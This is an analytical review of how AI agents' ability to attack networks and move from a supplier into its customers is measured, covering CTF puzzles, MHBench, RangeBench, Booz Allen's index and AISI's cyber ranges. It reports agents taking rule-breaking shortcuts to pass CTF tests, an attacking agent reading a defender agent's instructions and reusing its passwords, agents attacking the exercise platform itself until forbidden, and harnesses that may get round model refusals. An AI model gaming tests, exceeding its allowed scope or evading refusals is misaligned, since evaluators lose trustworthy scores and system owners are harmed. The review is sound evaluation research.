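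The study used AI judges from the Claude and GPT families, which also supplied two of the contestants. To reduce favoritism, the two judges worked independently. Security researchers rechecked 92 cases without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a solve was genuine and 86.7% of the verdicts that a flag lacked a demonstrated attack. This agreement is good, but the lower second figure suggests that the judges were somewhat too quick to call a solve a shortcut.

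An exposed flag can still be useful evidence. Real companies leave passwords where they shouldn't, and an intruder who finds one has no reason to carry out a more difficult attack. Noticing exposed passwords is a large part of the ability to move between organizations. But if the puzzle was meant to test a different skill, the evaluator can't tell which skill the score reflects without reading the log.

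Agents may also break a test's rules to pass it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute examined attempted rule-breaking shortcuts. Kouremetis audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 tasks and found that, under the baseline instructions, the average pass rate was 41.5% but only 26.1% of attempts were honest solves. Earlier audits found much less cheating. One by the US standards agency NIST found it in 0.3% of Cybench logs, and another found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. Counting failed attempts lowers NIST's figure, but most of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the models, the tasks and the strictness of the audit. Until evaluators agree on a standard, a CTF score without a log audit is best read as an upper limit on honest solves under those test conditions.

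### What CTFs can still show

CTFs are a reasonable way to find out which component skills an agent lacks. 3CB argues that testing a sample of specific skills from a broader framework gives meaningful information about a model, and that each success should show the ability to apply a particular technique. One 3CB challenge requires finding a password in a very long command history. An agent that repeatedly fails this challenge is unlikely to find a customer's credential among a supplier's files.

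Failing a CTF is good evidence that an agent lacks a skill only if the agent had enough time and attempts, as McFadyen and colleagues' results show. CTFs can also help explain the results of a larger test. If an agent stops halfway through a simulated intrusion but has already passed a CTF on the skill it needed there, the evaluator can look for a problem in its planning or its memory of earlier steps. CTFs have become less useful for this as agents have come to pass nearly all of them, although agents still show a weakness on Irregular's evasion challenges.

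CTF scores may track broader ability even though the puzzles leave much out. Vocabulary tests leave out most of what people do with language and still correlate well with reading comprehension. The natural way to check this is to compare models' CTF scores with their results on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to carry out a longer attack.

Nobody seems to have published the correlation between CTF and range results, but some of the data exists. McFadyen and colleagues draw on results for ten models on 71 CTF challenges, and five of those models also attempted a 32-step range. Mythos Preview had the best range result in AISI's April tests and was also strong on the CTFs. With five models, however, the correlation would be statistically significant at the usual two-sided 5% level only if the two rankings matched perfectly.

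Even a perfect match between CTF scores and range scores would be hard to interpret, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. Both scores would rise together even if the skills had little to do with each other, and a model's release date might predict its range result just as well as its CTF score does. A more useful comparison would test whether, among models released at about the same time and given the same budget, those with higher CTF scores also get further on the range. It should also use scores that count only demonstrated attacks, since Milner and colleagues found that models can rank differently under the two ways of scoring.

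Irregular's comparison of two models suggests that current CTFs are a weak stand-in. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 6 percentage points below GPT-6 Astra on small network-attack challenges but 32 points below it on long scenarios. The small challenges ranked the models correctly but greatly understated the gap between them. Even if CTF results did correlate with range results, this would establish a link to movement between organizations only if the ranges themselves contained an ownership boundary.

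### From scores to real-world risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, both of Cisco, object to inferring danger from capability scores of any kind. Risk assessment normally involves identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur and working out how bad the consequences would be. A benchmark specifies a hazard and helps estimate its frequency, because attackers are more likely to use a model that performs the task reliably. Their choice also depends on how much money the model saves, how many victims it lets them attack at once, how much expertise it requires and whether it helps them avoid detection.

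Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. The FBI's complaint center recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022 and studies had shown that language models write persuasive phishing emails. They suggest that writing the email was probably never what held attackers back, but acknowledge that attackers may have been slow to adopt the technology. CTFs could likewise test skills that don't limit attackers. An agent that excels at cryptography puzzles would add little to a supply-chain intrusion if the hard part is discovering which customers accept which credentials.

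The argument was published in 2025 with a case study of chatbots that answer attackers' questions, a use its authors judged to be a moderate risk. Sperisen and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, have since produced evidence that fits this judgment for chatbots but not for agents.

RAND gave a set of CTF challenges to human participants, some novices and some with technical or security backgrounds. They had up to eight hours and could use the best chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and the participants almost never solved the harder challenges. In 2026 the researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and the human overseers did little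 except deal with processes that had stopped responding.

This comparison is more useful for judging risk than a ranking against elite teams. It addresses two of Lukošiūtė and Swanda's adoption factors, cost and expertise, and shows that anyone who can install the software can now do tasks that most technical users couldn't do in 2025. It can't separate the effect of the newer models from that of the agent harness, because both changed between the two studies. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* found that adding a harness improved scores more than using the next generation of model, so the harness probably accounts for much of the improvement.

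The targets were still passive systems with known weaknesses. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future evaluations need active defenders, and point out that attack-only tests don't measure how much AI may be helping defenders. Their results also come from single targets. They show that novices can now get an agent to break into a vulnerable machine, but not whether the same agent would recognize and use that machine's connections to another company.

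In one RAND test, an agent found that a different model had already partly broken into the target, and it saved time and money by building on that progress. This is a flaw in the scoring, since the second model did not start from the same position as the first. The same head start would help an attacker in a real supplier's network, and the researchers warn that agents may exploit incompletely repaired systems faster and more cheaply than benchmarks suggest. If a supplier removes an intruder but misses one stolen credential, the next agent could use it to reach the supplier's customers.

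## Experiments on networks of many machines

An agent that breaks into one machine still has to work out where that machine's connections lead. In 2025, researchers began to test this on simulated company networks, where the data worth stealing is several machines away from the entry point. These experiments resemble an intruder's work inside a supplier much more closely than puzzles do. Their results depend heavily on the software, information or passwords that testers give the agent.

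### MHBench and the Incalmo tool layer

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) introduced MHBench, a set of 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. Some are modeled on known incidents, such as the 2017 theft of personal data from the credit bureau Equifax. Each agent had five attempts per network, each lasting up to 75 minutes. The researchers counted an agent as successful on a network if it obtained at least one critical asset (an important machine or set of data) in any attempt.

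Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 3 of the 40 networks when it wrote its own commands. With Incalmo, a software layer that lets the model give general instructions instead, it succeeded on 37. The successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 each.

The success rule is lenient, but Singer and colleagues also report stricter measures. With Incalmo, the model succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks. It obtained every critical asset on only 9, even when its five attempts were combined, partly because it sometimes stopped after obtaining the first asset. An agent that stops this early might take something valuable from a supplier and never look for a way into the supplier's customers.

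The researchers then tested which parts of the system mattered. They tried ten models of very different sizes on a subset of ten networks. With the full layer, each model succeeded on six to nine networks. When the models had to choose from a list of low-level actions instead of giving general instructions, none succeeded on any. On the Equifax network, the small model Claude Haiku 3.5 copied every database with Incalmo, while the larger Sonnet 4 copied a single file without it.

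Much of the ability therefore came from software that people had written. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 had to carry out its own general instructions in place of that software, it failed on all three networks tested. Anthropic, which employed one of the authors, acknowledged in an earlier account of the work that some of the tooling "was built specifically with these research scenarios in mind". The results are good evidence about networks of this kind but weaker evidence about others.

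Those results also come from old models. In 2026, Mayoral-Vilches ran Claude Opus 4.6 on eight MHBench networks without Incalmo, using a harness called CAI that had made no progress in the 2025 tests. In one-hour sessions, the agent captured 67 of 164 flags, including every flag on the four small and medium networks. This isn't a direct comparison, because CAI had also changed and some of the networks were smaller than those in the original study. Still, agents seem to need a layer like Incalmo less than they did.

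Some of the early failures are relevant to movement between organizations. On the three networks where Incalmo failed, the model had to look for weaknesses from outside the network and then again from inside. It did not seem to account for possible differences between the two sets of results.

Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, saw a similar problem on a 46-machine network built for a large cyber defense exercise. They tested two harnesses with Claude Sonnet 4.5, three runs each, and neither reached lateral movement. OpenHands, a general programming agent, broke in every time but searched only one small part of the internal network. Technical problems ended the runs after 2 to 5.5 hours, so the agents might have got further with more time. An agent that searches narrowly would struggle after moving from a supplier into a customer, because it would have to start searching again from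 the new position.

### RangeBench

Realistic networks take a lot of work to build. Tung and colleagues report that preparing two attack paths for their three-day exercise took expert red teamers up to 30 person-months. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automated this work. Its AI agents started with known software vulnerabilities, each in its own small test system, and combined them into networks where breaking into one machine opens the way to the next. The researchers kept a network only if an agent with working instructions could complete the whole attack. Of 1,840 candidates, 1,148 passed.

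The resulting benchmark, RangeBench, has 287 attack chains, each placed in networks of four sizes, with about 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible machines. Every chain has three steps, and an agent can reach each machine only through the one before it. The agent has one hour and 300 turns.

The agent also gets one of three levels of information. The lowest level consists of an entry address and a goal, and the middle level adds a map of the network. The highest level also includes the services to attack, the known vulnerability in each target and any credentials the chain requires. Jiang and colleagues ran each of four models once on each network in each condition. The next table shows the results for the highest level of information.

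| Model | Entered the first machine | Entered all three | Share of runs past the first machine that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 75.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 53.0% |

Between 24.5% and 47% of the runs that got into the first machine never finished, which Jiang and colleagues call a "sustained-compromise gap". This is a good reason not to infer from a single break-in that an agent can complete the chain, but it doesn't show that agents get worse as an attack goes on. Kimi-K3 entered the second machine in 64.2% of runs, so once it was inside the network it succeeded at each further step about 87% of the time, more often than at the first. The other three models averaged about 81%, 79% and 73% on the later steps, also better than on the first.

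One likely reason is that the weakest runs drop out early. For example, a run in which the model refuses to attack counts as a failure at the first step and is left out of the later percentages. The later targets may also have been easier. Jiang and colleagues note that runs would need to start from a standard position inside the network to separate the difficulty of later targets from the difficulty of sustaining a long attack.

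The next table shows how often each model completed the chain in networks of different sizes, again with the most information.

| Model | About 7 machines | About 12 | About 31 | About 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.9% | 50.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.1% | 42.8% | 39.4% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.9% | 37.6% | 34.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 29.0% | 25.8% | 22.5% | 19.2% |

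The attack chain is the same at every network size, and only the number of surrounding machines changes. Going from the smallest network to the largest lowered each model's performance by about 10 percentage points and increased the median time by 71% to 84%. On the largest networks, the median run took 57 to 64 minutes for three of the four models, so the one-hour limit probably caused some of the decline, which might be much smaller for an agent with a whole weekend.

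Each model had only one run per condition, so the results can't show how often the same agent would succeed on the same network. By contrast, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at its 32-step range, The Last Ones, and the model completed the range in three of them.

Jiang and colleagues treat the 287 chains as the independent observations because the four versions of each chain have so much in common. They give a margin of error of ±8 percentage points for each model's overall score and ±16 points for differences between scores. These margins are too wide to be certain of either the effect of network size or the ranking of models with neighboring scores. But they assume the worst case, and every model did worse at every increase in size, so the effect of size is probably real.

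### What a supplied credential changes

The information the agents received made a much larger difference than the size of the network.

| Model | Entry address and goal | Map added | Services, vulnerabilities and credentials added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 15.4% | 20.1% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.1% | 11.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 4.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% |

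The map helped a little, while the last package of information roughly tripled success. That package included credentials along with other information, and Jiang and colleagues ran no condition that withheld only the credentials, so it's impossible to say how much of the gain came from them. Naming a public vulnerability may also have helped a model recall how it works.

In the researchers' archive of Kimi-K3's runs, the model got into at least one machine in 52.5% of runs with only the map, and finished 38% of those. With the full package, it got into at least one machine in 73.7% of runs and finished 76% of those. The withheld information therefore mattered more for finishing a run than for getting into a first machine. Some of the unfinished runs may have run out of time while searching, which is part of the task.

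A run that gives the agent a credential along with its target tests only whether the agent can use the credential. It leaves out the search for the credential, which is most of the ability to move between organizations.

RangeBench also relies on software vulnerabilities more than many real intrusions do. In Mayoral-Vilches's tests on two ranges from the company CYBER RANGES, nearly all of the agent's progress came from default passwords, reused passwords and credentials it found along the way. It used a software flaw to compromise one machine. The menuPass group likewise entered its victims' networks with valid credentials from their service providers. RangeBench is a good test of chained exploitation, but its designers say it does not cover Windows domains, cloud identity services or attacks that branch.

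CyScenarioBench comes closer to testing the missing skill. Irregular describes lateral movement as deciding which credentials give access to which machines, when to move on and how to avoid alerting the defenders. The firm bases the benchmark's scenarios on real incidents. Some contain simulated employees whom the agent can try to deceive, and others have credentials hidden in recordings of meetings. The benchmark has three levels: single tasks, sequences of steps, and whole campaigns with several possible routes.

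Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't memorize them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking how many require the agent to find a credential. It is therefore hard to tell from GPT-6 Astra's 59% score on the benchmark how well the model finds credentials. An agent could score 59% by doing well at everything except finding credentials, or by being fairly good at everything.

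### Adding a defender

MHBench includes no defenders, so Mayoral-Vilches added AI defenders to two of its networks and varied where they worked. Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every session. The table shows how many flags it captured in an hour.

| Defense | Network of 6 machines | Network of 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
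| A separate defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Protecting one machine achieved little because the attacker could go through another with the same weakness. Protecting all of them stopped the attack completely, but on the larger network the defenders did this by making every server unreachable. A real company that did the same would lock out its own staff and customers. The experiment did not penalize this, so the results overstate how well a usable defense would have worked.

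A defender on the simulated technology company's network was less successful. It increased the time the attacker needed from about 4 hours to 12 and reduced the number of machines lost from 11 to 6, but the attacker still took control of the domain. The defender had changed the staff's passwords but not the default passwords on its own monitoring tools, whose records contained the new staff passwords.

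The tests on the CYBER RANGES networks seem to favor the defenders, who had a 30-minute head start and full knowledge of the systems. A customer is unlikely to get such a head start when someone breaks into its supplier. The attacker was also noisy, despite instructions to be stealthy, so Mayoral-Vilches thinks the results probably make detection look easier than it would be against a quieter attacker.

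An accident during the tests provides some evidence that agents can find access by themselves. In one run, the attacking agent shared a computer with the defending agent. It read the defender's instructions, found administrator passwords for the whole network that nobody had pointed it to, and used them to get around the defenses. When other attacks stalled, agents attacked the platform running the exercise until the researchers forbade it. None of this was movement between organizations, since one team ran all the machines.

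### Eighteen models and a cheap harness

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American consulting firm Booz Allen, describes a test of 18 American and Chinese models on a company network with security monitoring. Each model controlled a computer and issued commands one at a time, with no tool menu or supporting software. The firm used the network's own logs to score how far each model got through seven stages, with and without an employee's stolen credential.

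Four models gained full control of the network, but only Anthropic's Claude Mythos did so without the credential. Kimi K3, the model that did best on RangeBench, came fifth overall, so RangeBench probably understates what the strongest models of the time could do.

Half of each model's overall score in Booz Allen's ranking comes from a separate test of finding flaws in software, so the ranking does not order models by lateral movement. The intrusion score can also be misleading. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 50 without getting past credential theft, while GLM-5.2 scored 47 and took control of the network. An average over repeated attempts can be higher for a model that reliably completes the early stages than for one that occasionally finishes.

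Booz Allen then gave Claude Sonnet an attack harness and reports that Sonnet's performance "rivaled" that of Claude Mythos. Sonnet had ranked 15th of the 18 models, according to Constantin (2026, *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*). Its overall score without the harness was 13, against 80 for Mythos. Booz Allen gives no score or number of runs for Sonnet with the harness, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The cause is also uncertain, because the firm found that a model may refuse an attack in one setting and carry it out in another. The harness may therefore have overcome refusals as well as a lack of skill.

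Booz Allen (2026) published the index on the same day it launched a product for defending against AI attackers, so it had an interest in presenting the threat as severe. Scoring from logs guards well against exaggeration, but the claim about the harness is the least documented part of the report.

The ranking soon went out of date. By October 28, Booz Allen (2026) had tested 30 models, and three had reached what it calls "the autonomous frontier capability". The new leader, Claude Opus 5, took control of the network in every attempt, with and without the credential. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to attack where the firm lacked special authorization from their developers, so the results show little about their ability to attack.

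More elaborate harnesses are not always better. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 open-source harnesses built for security testing with two general programming agents that had only simple prompts. The programming agents scored 72 and 69, higher than most of the specialized harnesses. Three of the six harnesses that came with a library of security knowledge did significantly better without it, because the library often returned advice that didn't fit the target. Mayoral-Vilches found no verified advantage in using a team of agents instead of a single agent.

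A harness seems to help most when it supplies something the model lacks, such as a reliable memory. In Mayoral-Vilches's sessions of more than eight hours, the record of the agent's work grew too long for the model to read. CAI then summarized the record and dropped some of the credentials the agent had found. Saving key findings to files reduced these losses but did not eliminate them. An agent moving between organizations may well need to remember a password for days after finding it at a supplier.

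A score therefore measures a model and its harness together. Testing models without a harness is a reasonable way to compare them, but attackers can choose their own software, so a low score without a harness is weak evidence that a model would be of little use to them. The ranking of models can also change with the harness. Evaluators also need to know which decisions the harness makes. If it keeps a list of stolen credentials and shows the model where each one works, a good score for movement between organizations partly reflects the skill of the harness's developers.

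### Who owns the machines

Peng and colleagues sort existing benchmarks into five types: CTF puzzles, complete attacks on one machine, attacks on networks of several machines, exploitation of known vulnerabilities, and tests of a single phase of an attack. None of the five types takes account of who owns the systems. The table compares the tests in this section on that point, along with two related ones.

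| Test | Separate organizations | Defenders | Cloud identity service |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHBench | None described | None in the original study | None described |
| RangeBench | None described | None described | Not covered |
| CyScenarioBench | None described | Monitoring tools that react to the attacker | None described |
| Mayoral-Vilches's healthcare and government range | Two | One for both organizations | None described |
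| Booz Allen's index | None described | Security monitoring on one network | None described |

None of the five has two organizations with separate defenders and a trust relationship between them. The healthcare and government range comes closest.

With no defender, Claude Opus 4.6 took over the healthcare provider's domain in one session of about 11 hours without reaching the government agency. It needed five sessions to take over both. Mayoral-Vilches says this took longer because each organization required its own chain of attacks, which suggests two separate break-ins.

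However, the agent also cracked an administrator password that gave it access to six more machines, and the paper doesn't say which organization they belonged to. If some belonged to the other organization, the agent did use access gained at one to enter the other, but through a password that the range's designers had reused rather than through a business arrangement.

Five tests are too few to establish that no suitable benchmark exists. Jiang and colleagues cite two broadly similar benchmarks that are not in the table, AgentCyberRange and PACEbench. Specialized tests of cloud security may include identity services, and AI companies and governments may have private ranges that simulate several organizations. CyScenarioBench could also contain such a scenario that is not in Irregular's outline.

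Cost is one plausible reason for the gap. Sperisen and colleagues warn that tests with active defenders are "significantly more complex and expensive" than tests on passive systems. A test with two organizations would need two sets of defenders and a believable reason for one organization to accept the other's logins.

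## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges

Governments can afford to build realistic networks more easily than most research groups can. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published results from three cyber ranges, called The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy, in which an agent must carry out a whole attack without human help. AISI has no security product to sell, and it runs the leading models many times on the same network. Its December 2026 results from Zero Energy are among the strongest published evidence that AI agents can get through a well-secured company network, but every network AISI has reported on has a single owner.

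### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four subnets, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Experts planted weaknesses in the network and arranged them in a chain of 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. The agent starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in from outside.

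AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. This figure is probably rough, since even for its smaller cyber tasks, AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third and relied on estimates for the rest.

Cooling Tower has seven steps and focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. The version of Claude Mythos Preview that completed the longer range, The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts in April 2026 never finished Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the part with ordinary IT systems, so AISI warns that the failure doesn't necessarily show that the model is weak at attacking industrial equipment. Designers decide how much work counts as one step, so step counts from different ranges are not comparable.

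Neither range has active defenders or defensive software, and agents are not penalized for setting off alerts. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit on AISI's smaller tasks. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score. A 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI compared Mythos Preview with eight earlier models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, none of which had completed The Last Ones. The earlier models did not all have the same chance to complete it, because GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 could use only 10 million tokens per run, and four others had only five runs at the full budget.

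AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. The improvement came without a new model release, so a range score applies to a specific version of a model as well as a specific harness. AISI later reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, though press reports give differing figures.

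AISI attributes such gains mainly to general improvements in autonomy and programming rather than to training in hacking, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 had nearly completed The Last Ones, as The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports, so the range was becoming too easy to distinguish between the best models.

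### What ten runs can establish

With only ten runs, the observed success rate could differ substantially from the underlying rate by chance. The 95% Wilson interval is a standard way to show this uncertainty. It contains every underlying success rate that a conventional 5% significance test would not reject, given the observed result.

| Range | Model | Runs completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
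| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |

An agent that completes 3 of 10 runs could therefore have a true success rate as low as about one in nine or higher than one in two. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones twice as often as the April version. But by Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 37% of the time if the two versions were equally good. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

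The intervals are wider still for the four models that had only five runs at the full budget. When no run succeeds, the upper limit is 3.84 / (n + 3.84), where n is the number of runs, so five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 43%. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones in AISI's tests, but one of those four might have completed it with more attempts.

These intervals describe how reliably an agent succeeds on one network. Another hundred runs on The Last Ones would narrow them considerably but wouldn't show how the agent would do on other networks. RangeBench was better suited to showing that, since it tested each model once on each of hundreds of networks. AISI bases its estimates of the overall pace of progress on its smaller tasks, because it had only two ranges when it made them. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of tasks models could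 complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The next two leading models exceeded that trend.

### Average steps and completed attacks

AISI's charts for The Last Ones show the average number of steps completed. The April version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32 steps (69%) and finished 30% of its runs. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps (50%), more than two thirds of Mythos Preview's average, but finished none of its runs.

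Much of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 came from the three runs it completed. Its ten runs averaged 22 steps, for a total of 220. The three completed runs account for 96 of those, which leaves 124 for the other seven, or about 18 each. That is only slightly further than Opus 4.6 got on average.

This pattern suggests that some of the later steps were harder than the rest. If every step were equally hard and a run ended at its first failure, an agent averaging 22 steps would pass each step about 97.6% of the time and finish about 46% of its runs. An agent averaging 16 steps would finish about 22% of its runs and have a 9% chance of finishing none out of ten. Both models finished less often than they would under these assumptions, although with so few runs the difference could be due to chance.

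The average number of steps completed is useful despite this weakness. If one model finishes three times and another never does, that is weak evidence of a difference between them, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about 21% of the time. The average includes every run, even the failures, so it can show progress long before any model finishes. Steps can also show where an agent stops. For example, the open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

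But AISI points out that such curves don't show why an agent stalls. It may lack the technical skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan. Evaluators of movement between organizations would need to know, for example, whether an agent can't recognize a customer's credential or found it and then forgot it.

An average of 22 steps also doesn't show whether an agent always stops at the same point, which would matter a great deal if the 23rd step were the move into a second company.

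### Zero Energy

In April 2026, AISI predicted that ranges without defenses would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the most capable models. It then built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency. Zero Energy is the hardest so far. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, 2026) describes its purpose as testing whether models can find and exploit a route through a network whose designers had not planted one.

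The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the American security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and the NCSC helped review its security design. The network has three separate Active Directory forests, for corporate systems, management and research. A forest is the largest unit in Active Directory, Microsoft's software for managing accounts, and has its own accounts and administrators. Users of one forest cannot normally log in to another unless the administrators set up a trust between the two forests.

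The company also follows good security practice. Its staff use single sign-on, and its administrators do sensitive work from a dedicated computer. The network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and its machines run protective software. The agents started with a connection to the network but no credentials for any of the three forests. Their goal was administrative control of the research forest's Windows systems, and AISI gave them no further guidance.

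| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

GPT-6 Astra also began a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The five hours in the headline of Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) is presumably the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, since the model's median run took three times as long.

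These results are far more decisive than those from the older ranges. When all n runs succeed, the lower limit of the Wilson interval is n/(n + 3.84), so the interval is about 76% to 100% for twelve out of twelve and 74% to 100% for eleven out of eleven. Counting GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run as a failure would lower its interval to between 65% and 99%, but the model would still usually succeed on this network.

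Both Astra models succeeded every time, so the results don't show which is more reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra was clearly faster and cheaper in the median run. AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI models and expects to test other developers' models.

GPT-5.6 Sol served as a control, and its failures show that Zero Energy is not simply an easy range. The contrast would be hard to attribute to luck even if Sol had made only three attempts. With 12 successes and three failures in total, Sol would get all three failures by chance about once in 455 times.

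Sol had nearly completed The Last Ones, so a model can do very well on a chain of planted weaknesses and still fail every time on a hardened network. This is a good reason not to treat success on any one range, including Zero Energy, as evidence of general ability.

The Astra models also behaved in ways AISI had not seen in a range before. Zorz quotes AISI as saying that they "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools.

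### How far the caveats reach

AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards. This is the right choice for measuring ability, because a refusal would otherwise count as a failure. But it means the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released models.

A more serious problem is that a configuration error let the agents reach protected internal systems from their starting machine without first breaking into the company's outward-facing ones. They may have skipped a difficult part of the attack, so the result is weak evidence that they could break in from the internet. However, Sol failed every run, so if its runs had the same error, the extra access was not enough by itself for an agent to succeed.

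AISI also had to turn off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it did not work properly inside the simulation. This probably matters because AISI scored a run as solved when the agent recovered a secret belonging to the research forest's main administrator account, and the feature is meant to make some thefts of that general kind harder. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onward.

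Zero Energy had automated protective software but no people or AI systems responding to incidents. The median successful run lasted between 15 and 43 hours, which would give a real security team some time to notice and react. Mayoral-Vilches's experiments with AI defenders suggest that a response could make a large difference, although a slow or understaffed team might miss the attack. AISI's results show that protective software alone did not stop these models. They don't show how the models would do against a staffed defense.

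Other features may have made the range harder to attack than a real company. It had no employees to deceive and none of the neglected old systems found in most businesses. AISI also notes that a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

Zero Energy's most important omission for measuring movement between organizations is cloud identity. The range runs entirely on simulated local machines, while AISI says most organizations now rely on identity providers and other services in the cloud. It does not test whether an agent would recognize a token like those stolen from Drift, or know which company's data the token would give access to.

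The NCSC responded by urging organizations to reassess their resilience. That advice is reasonable even with these caveats, because GPT-6.2 Astra did what Sol could not, in a median of 15 hours and for $168. However, the advice only addresses defending a single organization's network.

### Three administrative domains and one owner

Zero Energy meets two of the four requirements for a test of movement between organizations, and does so better than most tests so far. The agents began without credentials and AISI did not point them to any, so they had to obtain their own access. They also had to complete the whole attack in one run, without anyone helping them past a failed step.

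It meets neither of the others, because the three forests belong to one company and there is no second company with its own defenders. AISI did not set out to test movement between organizations.

The result is strong evidence that agents can cross administrative boundaries. Each successful agent began with no privileges in the research forest and ended in control of it, although the forest had its own administrators and substantial protections. Zero Energy was a much harder test of this kind of boundary than MITRE's 2024 exercise, in which the testers followed a plan, but Zero Energy's score doesn't record the agent's route. Because of the configuration error, a solved run doesn't by itself show that the agent passed through the corporate or management forest.

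One could go further and argue that ownership would make little difference to an agent this capable. Zero Energy's agents got in without an account. When a supplier has a valid account at its customer, an intruder who finds the credential may be able to log in with it. On this view, moving from a supplier to a customer should often be easier.

This argument has some force, and a change of owner might not have stopped GPT-6.2 Astra. But AISI named the target, whereas an agent inside a supplier might have to learn from contracts, emails or configuration files that a particular customer exists, that the supplier has access to it and which credential provides that access. An agent that is skilled at attacking hardened services may still fail to enter another company because it never realizes that there is one to enter.

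The defenders' position would differ too. A customer that sees only its contractor logging in might find the crossing harder to detect than anything in Zero Energy, but each company could have a response team, which Zero Energy lacked.

A very capable agent might also have less need for a trust relationship, because it could break into a customer's network directly instead of going through the supplier. If both companies were compromised, an evaluator would have to check the logs, as in Mayoral-Vilches's healthcare and government range, before counting the result as movement between organizations. Zero Energy therefore provides no observed case of such movement, and its success rate can't be used to estimate how often an agent would succeed at it.

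### A test on AISI's own platform

Designers can unintentionally make a simulated network unrealistic, so AISI's test of its own research platform is a useful check. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AISI staff used several models to look for mistakes in how the platform was set up. AISI says the flaws were in its "live systems", but the agents worked in a staging environment, a separate testing copy with the same defenses as the version in daily use and no real data.

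The platform runs in Amazon's cloud. AISI assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. Such an attacker is a reasonable stand-in for an intruder who has taken over one employee's account.

AISI's staff tried three methods. In one, a coding agent reviewed the platform's source code. In another, an agent attacked the staging environment by itself. In the third, a security researcher directed the model, approved each action and followed up the best leads by hand.

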